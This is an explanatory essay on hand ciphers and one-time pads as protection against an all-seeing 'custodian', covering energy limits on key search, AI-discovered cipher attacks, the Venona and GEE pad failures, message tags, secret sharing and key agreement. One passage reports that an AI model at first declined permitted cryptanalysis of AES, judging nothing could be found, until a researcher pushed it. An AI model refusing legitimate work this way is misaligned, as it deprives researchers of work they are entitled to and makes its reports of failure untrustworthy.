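A custodian is powerful but still subject to physics, so finding a key may take more energy than it has. Landauer's limit, a result in thermodynamics, sets a minimum of kT ln 2 on the energy a computer needs to erase one bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of empty space, that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules. The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, enough for about 4 × 10⁵⁶, or 2¹⁸⁸, erasures at that temperature.

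Suppose the custodian captures all of the Sun's output with a shell of solar collectors and uses only one erasure per key, though a real test would take thousands. Trying every order of a Solitaire deck would take about 550 trillion years of sunlight, more energy than any single star could supply. LC4's key is 99 bits shorter, and trying every one would take 28 billionths of a second of sunlight. Even at a million erasures per key, it would take less than a thirtieth of a second.

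The limit applies only to erasing information, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough of its intermediate results to run backwards, could in principle test keys using far less energy. Nobody has built one on anything like this scale. A custodian could also use the energy of other stars. A hundred billion stars like the Sun would cut Solitaire's 550 trillion years to about 5,500.

Quantum computers would shorten the search too. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, takes a number of steps close to the square root of the number of keys, or about 2¹¹⁸ for Solitaire and 2⁶⁹ for LC4. The steps must run one after another, so extra machines help less than in an ordinary search, and halving the time takes four machines. At a billion billion steps a second, one machine would need about eight minutes for LC4 and twelve billion years for Solitaire. A trillion machines would still need about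 12,000 years for Solitaire.

A custodian confined to the solar system and to known kinds of computer therefore could not search every possible order of a Solitaire deck to find one that was truly random. But codebreakers rarely try every key. They look for a shortcut in how the cipher works, and key size is then a poor guide to the effort they need. An attack that took an hour on a laptop broke SIKE, a candidate for protecting data against quantum computers. Crowley reports that Mirdek, a card cipher he designed, "turns out to be very insecure". Nobody has proved that Solitaire or LC4 is free of shortcuts.

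### AI and the search for shortcuts

The HAWK attack of July 2026 was a shortcut of this kind. It halved the effective length of the key, so doubling the size of HAWK's keys would restore the old level of security.

Other results Anthropic published alongside it suggest that the size of the gain depends on how thoroughly people have already studied a cipher. Machine ciphers repeat the same scrambling round many times, and researchers practise on versions with fewer rounds. AES, the most widely used cipher for computer data, has ten rounds and has had more scrutiny than almost any other. Anthropic's model made the best attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack still requires the encryption of 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, far too many to be practical. LEA, a cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds. The best earlier attack on 13 of them took 2⁸⁶ steps, and the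 model found one that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full versions of both ciphers remain unbroken.

Hand ciphers have had much less study than LEA. They also resemble machine ciphers with most of the rounds removed, since a person has the patience for only a few simple moves per letter. Solitaire, for example, uses one round where Shiu's figure is 25. For both reasons, a capable AI would have a good chance of finding shortcuts in Solitaire or LC4.

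The slowness of hand work also gives some protection, because it limits how much ciphertext there is to attack. The attack on LEA uses up to 2³⁰ encrypted messages. At the necklace-maker's pace of a letter every minute and a half, a person would need about 3,000 years to write even that many letters. The custodian would have only a few hundred letters, probably none of its own choosing. The unicity distance shows that a few hundred letters contain enough information to determine the key, but not that there is a quick way to find it. Anthropic's results don't settle whether there is one, because none of the ciphers it names is a hand cipher.

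The lattice results of November 2026 have even less direct bearing on hand ciphers. An Anthropic model found a quantum algorithm for certain problems on lattices with a regular algebraic structure. A shuffled deck has no comparable structure, but the new American encryption standards rely on such lattices. An expert panel examined the algorithm in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). As the standards' keys grow in one particular way, their security rises much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. At the sizes people use, however, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, which is worse than older attacks. The panel expects improvements soon. NIST (2026), the American agency that sets the standards, assessed the findings and said it remained confident in the standards. The findings also strengthened the case for using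 lattices without the extra structure.

A footnote to the panel's assessment mentions that OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain general search problems always take exponentially long to solve. Any search for a key can be rewritten as a problem of that type, so a fast enough general method would threaten every short-key cipher, even those nobody had studied. So far the gain is small. The lattice attacks that use the refutation are only slightly faster than exponential, and a Solitaire deck written out as a logic puzzle would have many more unknowns than the 237 bits of its key. Still, the general difficulty of key searches is a weaker reason to trust a hand cipher than it was a year ago.

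An AI's failure to break a cipher is also weak evidence that the cipher is safe. Anthropic's model at first would not work on AES, on the grounds that there was nothing easy to find, and it made progress only after a researcher told it to look for new ideas. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put in. Without such records, nobody can tell whether LC4 has withstood a serious attempt to break it.

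People under a custodian would be worse off, since it would have no reason to tell them what it could read. Something similar has happened on a small scale. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that American agencies announced on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. Soghoian (2026) complained in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the government would not say which encryption was affected. Outsiders had to guess from the official advice. Valsorda (2026) inferred in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys, commonly used to agree on secrets online, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Users of LC4 would have no such advice and might find out that their cipher had failed only when the custodian acted on a message.

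The custodian can also store every ciphertext and try again to break it once it has a better method. The message DAWN is worth little by noon, so a short-key cipher might protect it for long enough. A list of a group's members would endanger them for the rest of their lives, so its cipher would have to withstand everything the custodian learned in that time.

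## Making and using pads without machines, and how real pads failed

Two people who would rather not trust Solitaire or LC4 can make their own one-time pads with two dice. Governments had machines and staff to make pads, yet in the Second World War both the Soviet Union and Germany used flawed ones that American codebreakers learned to exploit.

### A page of key from two dice

The dice should look different, say one red and one white. The writer subtracts one from each die, multiplies the red result by six and adds the white one. The total is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 35. The numbers 0 to 25 stand for A to Z, and the writer throws again if the total is higher. A red 3 and a white 6 give 2 × 6 + 5 = 17, which is R. A red 5 and a white 4 give 4 × 6 + 3 = 27, so the writer throws again.

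Of the 36 results, 26 count, so a letter takes about 1.4 throws on average and a page of 250 letters takes about 350. At ten seconds a throw, the page takes nearly an hour, and the writer still has to copy it for the partner.

Wrapping round, as in enciphering, to avoid wasting throws would bias the pad. If 26 stood for A, 27 for B and so on up to 35 for J, each letter from A to J would come up twice as often as each of the others.

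A die may also be uneven. Poelstra's *Codex32* presents a booklet of paper worksheets for making and protecting Bitcoin keys by hand, including one that removes bias from dice with a method named after the mathematician John von Neumann. The method is easiest to follow with a coin. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time. The writer flips it twice, ignores the pair if both flips agree, and otherwise writes down the first result. The probability of heads then tails is 0.6 × 0.4, and that of tails then heads is 0.4 × 0.6, so the two are equally likely however bent the coin is. With this coin, the writer throws away about half the pairs.

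Poelstra warns that people make frequent mistakes even in sums they have done many times. His users spend 30 to 60 minutes on a checksum, a calculation that reveals copying errors, and do it twice. The key they are protecting has at least 128 bits, while a 250-letter pad page has about 1,175 bits.

### Letters out of one's head

Writing down whatever letters come to mind would be quicker, but *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences* (Angelike and Musch, 2024) reports a basic consensus that people fall into patterns that make them predictable. In one experiment in *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, people who were trying to be random repeated their previous answer 4% of the time, compared with 15% when the researchers shuffled the same answers. In one version of the task, people also moved to a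 neighbouring value 46% of the time, compared with 29% after shuffling. *An improved modeling approach to investigate biases in human random number generation* reports that people often reuse particular pairs of numbers.

A watcher can use such habits. If somebody never writes the same key letter twice in a row, a double letter in the ciphertext cannot come from a double letter in the plaintext, so four ciphertext letters whose middle two match cannot stand for MEET. This habit alone gives away little, since it leaves the writer 25 choices for each key letter instead of 26. But people have many habits, and a custodian that has watched someone write for years may know most of them.

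*A Re-Examination of “Bias” in Human Randomness Perception* offers some contrary evidence. It found that people who had just watched a random source produced sequences "remarkably similar" to random ones. But the sample was small, and the study used measures that suit the way people experience chance, whereas a codebreaker would look for whatever helps predict the next letter.

### How much an imperfect key leaks

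A slightly uneven key does not ruin a pad, and a simple formula limits the damage. If H(K) is the entropy of a key of n letters, in bits, then

leak ≤ n × log₂ 26 − H(K).

The leak is the average amount of information the watcher learns about the message from the ciphertext. Information is symmetrical, so this equals the amount someone would learn about the ciphertext from the message. The leak is therefore how much the uncertainty about the ciphertext falls once someone knows the message. For n letters, that uncertainty starts at no more than n × log₂ 26 bits, or 4.7 bits a letter, and falls to H(K), because only the key is still unknown.

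If the key has 4.5 bits of entropy per letter instead of 4.7, a message of 1,000 letters leaks at most about 200 bits. If the writer lets 26 to 35 stand for A to J, the limit is about 86 bits.

The harm from a 200-bit leak depends on how it is spread over the message. A thousand letters of English carry about 1,500 bits, so an even leak would leave most of the message in doubt. But a key also averages 4.5 bits a letter if 957 of its letters are perfectly random and the watcher knows the other 43. The watcher can then read 43 letters of the message outright, enough for a name and an address.

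The formula also shows why using a key twice is much worse than using a slightly uneven one. A key used for two messages supplies enough randomness for only one of them, so the limit on the leak is 4.7 bits for each pair of letters, more than the roughly 3 bits that two letters of English carry.

### Soviet pages printed twice

During the Second World War, Soviet missions in the United States sent their important telegrams over commercial lines, and the US Army collected copies. *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996) includes an account by Cecil Phillips, one of the codebreakers, of how the telegrams were enciphered. A Soviet clerk looked up each word or common phrase in a codebook, which gave a four-digit number. The clerk then added digits from a pad page to the code digits, one at a time, and dropped any tens, so 7 + 8 gave 5. Each page held 60 groups of five digits.

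For a few months in early 1942, the cipher centre of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pages of key and bound them into separate pads. Phillips did not know why, but Hatch (2022), in *Venona*, thinks the pressure of war probably caused this, as German armies were approaching Moscow. He adds that the Soviets distributed the duplicates so cleverly that none of their own users could tell that pages had been duplicated.

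Some pages went both to the KGB and to trade officials, who mostly sent telegrams about American war supplies. Here is what happened when both used the same page, with invented code numbers:

| | Trade telegram | KGB telegram |
|---|---|---|
| Code number | 4127 | 8305 |
| Key from the duplicated page | 5864 | 5864 |
| Digits sent | 9981 | 3169 |

As with DAWN and DUSK, subtraction cancels the key. If we subtract digit by digit and add ten to any negative result, 3169 minus 9981 is 4288, and so is 8305 minus 4127. A codebreaker who suspects that the trade telegram has 4127 at this point can add 4288 to it, without carrying, to get 8305 for the KGB telegram. If 8305 makes sense there, the guess was probably right.

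The American project began on 1 February 1943 with Gene Grabeel, who had been a schoolteacher weeks earlier, and one army lieutenant. That autumn another lieutenant, Richard Hallock, found signs in the trade telegrams that pad pages had been duplicated. In November 1944 his colleagues made a breakthrough that led them to hundreds of pages used by both the KGB and the trade officials. Removing the key left only code numbers, so the linguist Meredith Gardner had to reconstruct the codebook as well. He read his first KGB telegrams in 1946, about two years after the KGB had sent them.

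The codebreakers translated about 3,000 messages, many of them incomplete, according to *Venona Story*, a history by the American National Security Agency. The share they could read depended on how many duplicate pages the Soviet clerks had happened to use. They could read 1.8% of the KGB telegrams sent from New York to Moscow in 1942, 15% of those sent in 1943 and 49% of those sent in 1944. For telegrams sent from Washington in 1945, the share was 1.5%. Even finding a duplicate often wasn't enough. By August 1958, analysts had matched 3,116 KGB messages with others but had issued only 1,266 translations, according to Benson (1995), who wrote a secret internal history of the project.

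The project ran until 1980, but the codebreakers never read passages whose key the Soviets had used only once. This is good evidence that the pad is secure when each key is used only once, since the codebreakers knew the method and had decades to try. The project also shows the danger of an adversary storing intercepted messages. Phillips believed that Moscow learned of the flaw from its own spies, but by the late 1940s its clerks had used most of the duplicate pages and could not take back telegrams that the Americans had already copied.

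A custodian would find duplicates far faster. Comparing every pair in a million pages of ciphertext takes about 500 billion comparisons, and a thousand processors each making a million comparisons a second would finish in under ten minutes. Unlike the Soviet clerks, two people who throw their own dice and make exactly two copies of the pad know that no third copy exists.

### German pads printed by wheels

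The German Foreign Office almost always used each page of key only once, but the key was not random. NSA's *The GEE System* describes the cipher, which American codebreakers called GEE. Clerks turned messages into five-digit code numbers and added key from sheets of 48 five-digit groups. Some sheets had perforations so that clerks could destroy each page as they used it. The British codebreaker John Tiltman saw captured pads with as many as eight signatures on the back, certifying the security measures taken during production.

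A printing frame with 48 numbering machines produced the sheets. Each machine had five wheels, and each wheel carried the ten digits in a mixed order. The wheels stepped forward between sheets, but when certain digits came up, the wheels to their right stayed still for one step. Schauffler, a senior cryptanalyst at the Foreign Office, described all this accurately in a 1928 study, which Waggoner and Jacke quote in the last part of *The GEE System*. He knew that the frame would repeat itself after 100,000 sheets, but he was reassured because a sheet of 240 digits could come out in 10²⁴⁰ ways, while the corresponding figure for the Enigma cipher machine had only eleven digits.

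But once somebody had set the wheels, the frame could print only one series of sheets, in a fixed order. The leftmost wheel of each machine moved one step for every sheet. In Schauffler's example, its digits run 5, 7, 2, 8, 9, 4, 1, 6, 3, 0 and then repeat. Anyone who had ten successive sheets in the order of printing could therefore predict the first digit of all 48 groups on the eleventh, a fifth of the sheet's digits.

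The leak formula shows how little randomness the frame contained. If nobody rearranged the wheels during a run, every sheet was determined by the order of the digits on 240 wheels, the wheels' starting positions and which digits held other wheels still. Even if all of these were random and secret, they would amount to about 5,900 bits. A sheet of truly random digits has about 800 bits, so the frame could print 100,000 sheets from only as much randomness as seven or eight truly random sheets contain.

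A simple test such as counting digits would not have revealed the problem, because each machine printed every five-digit number exactly once over a full run, making the digit counts perfectly even. According to another NSA history, American analysts who studied 3,600 photographed pages of the key at first judged it "essentially random", but a later study of the same pages reopened the attack. A page can look random and still be predictable, so people who make a pad with dice should judge it by how they made it.

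US Army codebreakers worked out how the printing mechanism behaved, and British colleagues joined them in January 1945. Tiltman writes that reconstructing the first few wheel patterns let them solve a large part of the traffic between Berlin and Tokyo. By then the Americans had been intercepting messages in this cipher for more than ten years, and the total eventually reached 357,802 pad sheets. For about two years after the war, whenever Tiltman explained that another country's messages were unreadable because of one-time pads, he sensed that his superiors thought he was not really trying.

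Poor randomness can do damage even when it leaves the messages secure. Crypto Museum's *One-Time Pad* retells the story of a Cuban radio station that broadcast enciphered messages to Russian spies in the United States. The station filled the gaps with dummy messages to hide when it was sending real ones, but the dummies never contained the digit 9. A hundred random digits have about a one in 38,000 chance of containing no 9. The FBI noticed the missing digit, picked out the real messages and matched their times to a couple it had under surveillance, and arrests followed.

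### Forecasting a throw and seeing it

Dice and coins obey ordinary mechanics, so a superintelligence that knew exactly how one left the hand could in principle calculate how it would land. A coin that turns twenty times a second and stays in the air for half a second makes twenty half turns. One half turn more or fewer reverses the result, so predicting it requires knowing the spin and the flight time to within a few per cent. A good camera could measure the spin that closely once the coin was in the air. To predict the result before the flip, the custodian would have to predict how a thumb will move just as precisely, and even the person flipping the coin can't control their thumb that well.

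Dice are harder to forecast because they bounce. If each bounce multiplied a small error in the forecast by ten, five bounces would turn an error of a thousandth of a degree into one of a hundred degrees, enough to predict the wrong face. But an instrument that could measure a throw so finely could normally also read the dice after they land. The custodian would have little use for forecasting unless it could see the throw but not the result, so the main danger to the page is a camera in the room.

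A watcher who sees neither could still exploit a steady physical bias, and the best measurements of one come from coins. In *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) had 48 people make 350,757 flips. The coins landed on the side that had faced up at the start 50.8% of the time. An earlier physical model, in which a flipped coin wobbles and so spends slightly more of its flight with the starting side up, had predicted about 51%. Individual rates ranged from about 49% to 60%, and the bias shrank with practice. Heads came up 50.0% of the time overall, so the bias helps only a watcher who knows which side faced up at the start of each flip.

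Five coins can replace the two dice. They give 32 results, and the writer keeps 26 of them. At the average bias, a thousand letters made this way would leak at most about one bit, even to a watcher who knew the starting side of every coin. For the person who reached 60%, the limit would be roughly 150 bits.

Von Neumann's method removes this bias if the writer starts every flip with heads up, because every flip then has the same bias towards heads. It fails if the writer starts each flip with the side that landed up on the previous one, as the volunteers did. Each letter written down then matches the side showing just before its pair of flips 50.8% of the time. Shaking the coins in a closed cup avoids this problem.

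Two people can also protect themselves against a bad or observed throw by each making a page in a different place and adding the two pages letter by letter. The resulting key is perfectly random if either page was. A watcher who saw only one page being made would learn nothing about the key.

### Destroying pages and supplying a group

The custodian may have stored the ciphertext, so a used page remains dangerous until its owners destroy both copies, along with the sheet underneath if the pencil dented it. Unused pages are a risk for as long as they are kept. Cold War spies received pads hidden in travel kits and walnuts, and KGB agents in Western Europe favoured walnuts until the West Germans found out. In 1969, as Crypto Museum recounts, the Dutch intelligence service found a partly used pad in the home of a man working for East Germany. The pages he had destroyed were safe, but anyone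 holding the rest could have read any messages sent to him using them.

Two correspondents also need a rule for who uses which page. If both write on the same day and take the next unused page, they encipher two messages with the same key. To avoid this, one can work from the front of the pad and the other from the back, as long as they stop before they meet.

The number of pads a group needs grows roughly with the square of its membership. For 100 people to write privately to one another, the group needs 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 different pads, and each member has to hide 99 of them. Unless members can agree on a key without meeting, the group also needs 4,950 private handovers. If every pair used one 250-letter page a month, the group would use 59,400 pages a year. Making them with dice would take about 57,000 hours, or eleven hours a week for each member.

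The group could share a single pad in 100 copies, but then one captured copy would expose everybody, and members who could not consult each other would sooner or later use the same page. *Some Principles*, a technical paper by an experienced codebreaker, notes that pads are economical when each person reports on a separate pad and the holders have no need to write to one another. A group arranged this way needs only 99 pads, one for each member who writes to the organiser. The organiser can then read every message, as could a custodian that watched the organiser's desk, and must re-encipher any message from one member to another.

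## Authentication, secret sharing and key agreement against an unlimited eavesdropper

A one-time pad hides a message but does not stop anyone from changing it. Suppose the custodian intercepts UEFI and guesses from the pair's early bedtimes that it means DAWN. The custodian subtracts DAWN from DUSK letter by letter, which gives 0, 20, 22, 23, and adds these numbers to UEFI to get UYBF. The recipient deciphers UYBF with the correct key, reads DUSK and arrives half a day late.

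If the message had been DUSK, the same change would have produced DOOH, and the recipient would have known something was wrong. Groups that use short codes to save key lose this protection. With the list of 26 one-letter orders, any change to the letter produces another valid order. With the coin-toss scheme, the custodian can reverse the message by swapping "dawn" and "dusk", without guessing anything.

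### A tag for each message

To detect changes, the writer can add a tag, a number worked out from the message and a second secret key. The pair agree on a prime number p, which need not be secret, and share two random numbers, a and b, from 0 to p − 1. The tag for a message m is

t = (a × m + b) mod p.

With p = 101, a = 17, b = 42 and the message 25, the sum is 17 × 25 + 42 = 467. Subtracting 101 four times leaves a tag of 63. The recipient repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ.

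Suppose the custodian wants to replace 25 with 30. It has seen the message and its tag, and for each possible a, exactly one b gives 63. That leaves 101 possible keys, including these:

| a | b | Tag for 25 | Tag for 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| 1 | 38 | 63 | 68 |
| 2 | 13 | 63 | 73 |
| 17 | 42 | 63 | 47 |
| 100 | 88 | 63 | 58 |

The tag for 30 is 63 + 5a, modulo 101. Because 101 is prime, the 101 keys produce each tag from 0 to 100 exactly once. The keys are equally likely, so any tag the custodian picks has a 1/101 chance of being right, even with unlimited computing power.

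Battarbee, Goswami and colleagues (2026) call this family of methods the "one-time pad of authentication" in *Authentication in Quantum Networks*. The protection is slightly weaker than the pad's, because a forger can always guess a valid tag by luck. Choosing a larger p makes the chance as small as the pair like, but never zero. Each attempt gives the forger another chance, so a reader who receives a bad tag should treat it as a warning.

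*Codes Which Detect Deception* (Gilbert, MacWilliams and Sloane, 1974) introduced the authentication problem with an imagined casino whose manager under-reported the slot machine takings to the owner. The manager could read and replace the enciphered record from each machine but did not know its key. The paper's solution needed a long key for a long message. In *New hash functions and their use in authentication and set equality* (1981), Wegman and Carter found that a short key was enough.

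One way to tag a long message is to treat its letters as the coefficients of a polynomial. The usual advice is to encipher first and then tag the ciphertext, so for UEFI, which is 20, 4, 5, 8, the tag is

t = (20a + 4a² + 5a³ + 8a⁴ + b) mod 101.

The writer multiplies the last number by a, adds the number before it, and continues in this way to the first number, subtracting multiples of 101 along the way. With the same a and b as before, the tag is 98. If the custodian substitutes UYBF, the tag it chooses will be right for at most four of the 101 values of a, because a fourth-degree equation has at most four solutions. The pair must also fix the length of their messages, because A counts as zero and the custodian could otherwise add an A to the end of UEFI without changing the tag.

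*Protecting Communications Against Forgery* (Bernstein, 2003) applies the same argument to computers, with messages of up to a million blocks and about 2¹²⁸ possible values of a. A forger has less than one chance in 2¹⁰⁸. People working by hand have to accept a higher chance of forgery. With p = 1,000,003, each group of four letters can count as one number, and the chance of forging a 250-letter page is at most about one in 16,000. But the tag takes 63 multiplications of six-figure numbers, or more than five hours at five minutes each. For a four-letter order, two tags with p = 101 and separate keys take eight easy multiplications and give a forger about one chance in 640.

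The pair cannot safely use the same a and b for two messages. If the custodian sees the tag 63 for 25 and 47 for 30, it can subtract one equation from the other to find that a is 17, then work out that b is 42. Wegman and Carter proposed keeping a and changing only b, which hides each tag as a pad hides a letter. Portmann (2012), in *Key recycling in authentication*, found that their argument missed a leak, because a forger who learns whether the reader accepted a false message also learns something about a. With p = 101, each rejection rules out one value of a, so a hundred failed forgeries would reveal it. Portmann proved that the pair can still keep using a, because the leak adds no more risk per message than the original chance of forgery. Each new message then needs only one fresh random number below 101, which takes less randomness than two pad letters.

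A tag does not stop the custodian from blocking a message or delivering it a day late, though the writer can date the text so that the reader notices a delay. Tags also work poorly when a group shares a single key because, as Bernstein notes, anyone who can check a tag can also make one. Any member could therefore send orders in another member's name.

### Dividing a secret among several people

The numbers 42 and 17 also describe a straight line, 42 + 17x, and the tag 63 is its value at x = 25. The forger fails because one point does not determine a line. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) uses the same fact to divide a secret among people who don't fully trust one another.

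Suppose the secret is 42. The person dividing it picks a random slope, say 17, and gives out the heights of the line at 1, 2 and 3, again with wrapping at 101:

| Member | Share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 42 + 17 = 59 |
| 2 | 42 + 34 = 76 |
| 3 | 42 + 51 = 93 |

Any two members can recover the secret. The first two subtract 59 from 76 to get the slope, 17, and then subtract 17 from 59 to get the secret, 42. The first and third members' shares differ by 34 over two steps, so they also get a slope of 17. A custodian that captures only the first member learns that the secret plus the slope is 59. That share is in effect the secret encrypted with a one-time pad, with the random slope as the key, so it reveals nothing about the secret.

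To require three members instead of two, the divider uses a curve with an extra random term in x², and each further member required adds a random term in the next power of x. Shamir compares his scheme with padlocking a cabinet so that it opens only when at least six of eleven scientists are present. That would take 462 padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys, whereas his scheme gives each scientist one number to carry.

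Suppose any three of five members can recover the secret. If the group loses two shares completely and the custodian finds two others, the group can still recover the secret, but the custodian can't. However, any three members can prevent recovery by refusing to cooperate.

The group can also replace its shares without changing the secret. With a new slope of 50, the shares become 92, 41 and 91. A custodian that found the first member's old share last year and the second member's new share today would combine 59 with 41 and get the wrong secret, 77. Replacing the shares protects the secret only if the members destroy their old ones, and somebody has to deliver the new ones.

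Poelstra's codex32, the paper system for Bitcoin keys, uses Shamir's method with an alphabet of 32 characters instead of the numbers up to 100. Poelstra and his co-authors designed it so that users can do every step with lookup tables, and the booklet includes cut-out paper wheels and worksheets. Users can make up to 31 shares and can require anywhere from two to nine of them to recover the secret.

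To make a set in which any two shares recover the secret, the user rolls dice for the characters of two initial shares and adds a 13-character checksum to each. The user then combines these two shares with the wheels and worksheets to derive as many others as they want. If the initial checksums are right, the later ones will be too, so a failed check reveals a mistake in the arithmetic. By Poelstra's estimates, deriving a share takes 5 to 10 minutes for each share used. Making a set of five this way, including the checksums, would take four to eight hours.

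The smallest codex32 secret holds only about 27 letters of one-time pad, so a 250-letter page of pad would take nearly ten times as much handwork. A longer, 256-bit version could hold the order of a Solitaire deck.

This protects a group better against one captured member than against one disloyal member, who can hand in a false share. If the second member says 80 instead of 76, the first member calculates a slope of 21 and a secret of 38. The second member knows the lie lowered the answer by 4 and can work out the true secret, 42, while the first has the wrong one. The codex32 checksum does not prevent this, because it uses no secret and anyone can compute a valid one for a false share. A third member's share would expose the fraud, since the three points would not lie on a line, and a fourth would show who had lied. Any informer among the members who recover the secret also learns it.

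### Agreeing on a key in full view

Tags and pads need a key that both people already hold, and secret sharing needs someone to deliver the shares privately. Two people with no shared secret might hope to agree on a key by talking, even though the custodian hears every word.

A scheme that often occurs to people imitates a box with two padlocks. Alice wants to send Bob the key letter M, which is 12. Working modulo 26, she adds a private number, 17, and sends 3. Bob adds his own private number, 5, and sends back 8. Alice subtracts her private number and sends the result, which happens to be 17 as well. Bob subtracts his 5 and reads 12. Neither has told the other their private number, but the custodian can recover M by adding the first and third messages and subtracting the second (3 + 17 − 8 = 12).

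Cleverer schemes fail as well, whatever operations they use. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss coins out of sight and base what they say on the results. At the start, Alice's tosses reveal nothing about Bob's. Her first message depends only on her own tosses, so it rules out some of her possible sequences but none of his. Bob's reply depends on his tosses and on Alice's message, which the eavesdropper has also heard, so it rules out some of his sequences but no more of hers. However long they talk, the eavesdropper is left with one list of sequences that Alice might have tossed and another for Bob, and any sequence on one list could have occurred with any on the other.

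Each sequence on Bob's list leads to one key. Every sequence on Alice's list could have occurred with it, so if the scheme always gives Alice and Bob the same key, all of Alice's sequences must lead to that key. The eavesdropper therefore needs to find only one sequence on Alice's list and work out the key as Alice would. This search might take longer than the age of the universe on any real computer, but an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power can finish it.

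Allowing the scheme to fail occasionally does not help. *Information-Theoretically Secure Secret-Key Agreement by NOT Authenticated Public Discussion* (Maurer, 1997) uses an inequality which implies that Alice's key can give no more information about Bob's key than the eavesdropper gets from the conversation. *Security Formalizations and Their Relationships for Encryption and Key Agreement* (2014) contains a related bound on how far the result must fall short of a perfect secret key. For a single random key letter, the shortfall is at least 25/26, the same as if Alice read the letter aloud.

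Yet strangers agree on keys over the internet all the time by public-key methods. In the oldest method, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976, Alice and Bob might use the prime 101. Alice privately picks 9 and announces 2⁹ mod 101, which is 7. Bob privately picks 13 and announces 2¹³ mod 101, which is 11. Alice raises Bob's 11 to the power of 9, Bob raises Alice's 7 to the power of 13, and both get 75 mod 101. An eavesdropper who tries the powers of 2 soon finds that 9 gives 7, and can then calculate 75. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows how to finish this search in a reasonable time.

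The conversation therefore determines the key, and only the difficulty of calculating the key protects it. Bernstein points out that there is no proof that the calculation is hard, and *Rigorous Security Proofs for Practical Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) describes confidence that such problems are hard as provisional, since people have repeatedly overestimated their difficulty. A recent example is the common elliptic-curve version of the method, which Valsorda thinks is probably broken or badly weakened. Poelstra does not know whether anyone can carry out a secure exchange of this kind by hand.

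### Exceptions to the proof

The proof assumes that Alice and Bob start with nothing in common and that the eavesdropper hears exactly what they hear. Cryptographers have found several ways to agree on a key when one of these assumptions is false.

Quantum key distribution sends signals that an eavesdropper cannot measure without disturbing them. Alice and Bob compare some of their results to see whether anyone has listened. As Battarbee and colleagues explain, they must authenticate this comparison, or an active watcher could impersonate each of them to the other. They could authenticate it with a short key they already share, and then produce as much new key as they liked. But they would need optical equipment, which a custodian in control of technology could withhold or tamper with.

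In *Secret key agreement by public discussion from common information*, Maurer (1993) considered a simpler source of secrecy, in which two people imperfectly observe the same thing. They might write down random digits, each 0 or 1, from a satellite or a distant radio source. Suppose Alice and Bob each get 20% of the digits wrong and the custodian gets only 10% wrong. Bob's record then differs from Alice's in 32% of places, and the custodian's differs from Alice's in 26%.

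Bob can still come to know Alice's digits better than the custodian does if he and Alice discard some of them. They take the digits in pairs, and each announces whether the two digits in a pair are the same. They discard the pair if their answers differ and keep only its first digit if their answers match. A wrong digit survives only if Bob's record differed from Alice's in both places, so his error rate falls to 18%. The custodian cannot choose which pairs survive, and its error rate falls only to 21%. After three rounds, Bob is wrong about 0.24% of the remaining digits and the custodian about 1.2%. Alice and Bob can then correct their last errors in public and combine many digits into a few that the custodian cannot predict.

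This is slow, because only about 45 of every thousand digits survive three rounds, and together they contain less than one bit of secret information. One pad letter would take roughly 6,000 broadcast digits. Maurer reports a proof that a key is possible whenever a passive eavesdropper makes any errors. No scheme works against an active eavesdropper that hears at least as well as either Alice or Bob, because it can add errors to its own record and imitate that person perfectly. A custodian would probably have better receivers than its subjects, and if it ran the satellite, it would know every digit before sending it.

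The bounded-storage model assumes that the eavesdropper can hear everything perfectly but can't store it all. Somebody broadcasts a huge stream of random digits, and Alice and Bob each record the digits at randomly chosen positions. After the broadcast, they announce their positions and use the digits they both recorded. An eavesdropper that didn't store those digits can't recover them, even if it later gains unlimited storage and computing power.

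Two people with notebooks cannot use this method securely against a custodian. If each records 10,000 digits from a broadcast of a million, they can expect to have 100 in common, but the custodian can store the whole broadcast in less than half a megabyte. If the broadcast had 10²¹ digits, which a custodian might conceivably be unable to store, their chance of sharing even one digit would be about one in ten trillion.

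Playing cards come closer to something people could use. In an example from Gasarch and Ulrich's *Secret Sharing With Cards*, Alice, Bob and an eavesdropper, Eve, are each dealt three cards from a set numbered 1 to 9. Suppose Alice has 1, 2 and 3, and Bob has 4, 5 and 6. Alice picks one card from her hand and one from outside it, and announces that she has either 1 or 4. Bob says that he has the other. Both now know who has which card, but to Eve the two possibilities are equally likely. They agree that the secret bit is 0 if Alice has the lower card and 1 if she has the higher one. If Alice had named 1 and 7, Bob would have said that he had neither. Eve would then know where both cards were, so the players would set them aside and try again. With this deal, Alice and Bob always get at least one secret bit before they run out of cards.

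No amount of computing helps Eve, because the deal gives Alice and Bob related information that she lacks. Larger keys need many more cards. Fischer and Wright's *Multiparty Secret Key Exchange Using a Random Deal of Cards* proves that a method for several players works if the deck is large enough. For two people who each hold a third of the deck and want five bits, about one pad letter, its guarantee holds only with nearly two trillion cards. The paper mentions a proposed improvement that appears to need far fewer. Alice and Bob do best when Eve gets no cards. If they divide an ordinary pack equally, each can work out the other's hand, and they share about 49 secret bits, or ten pad letters.

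Gasarch and Ulrich regard the method as more of a game than a practical tool, though they report that bridge authorities banned a bidding system based on similar ideas. Under a custodian, the players would have to hide both the shuffle and the faces of the cards. A good enough camera could follow each card through a shuffle if the starting order were known. If the players had a place where nothing could see the cards, one could hand the other a whole page of one-time pad there.

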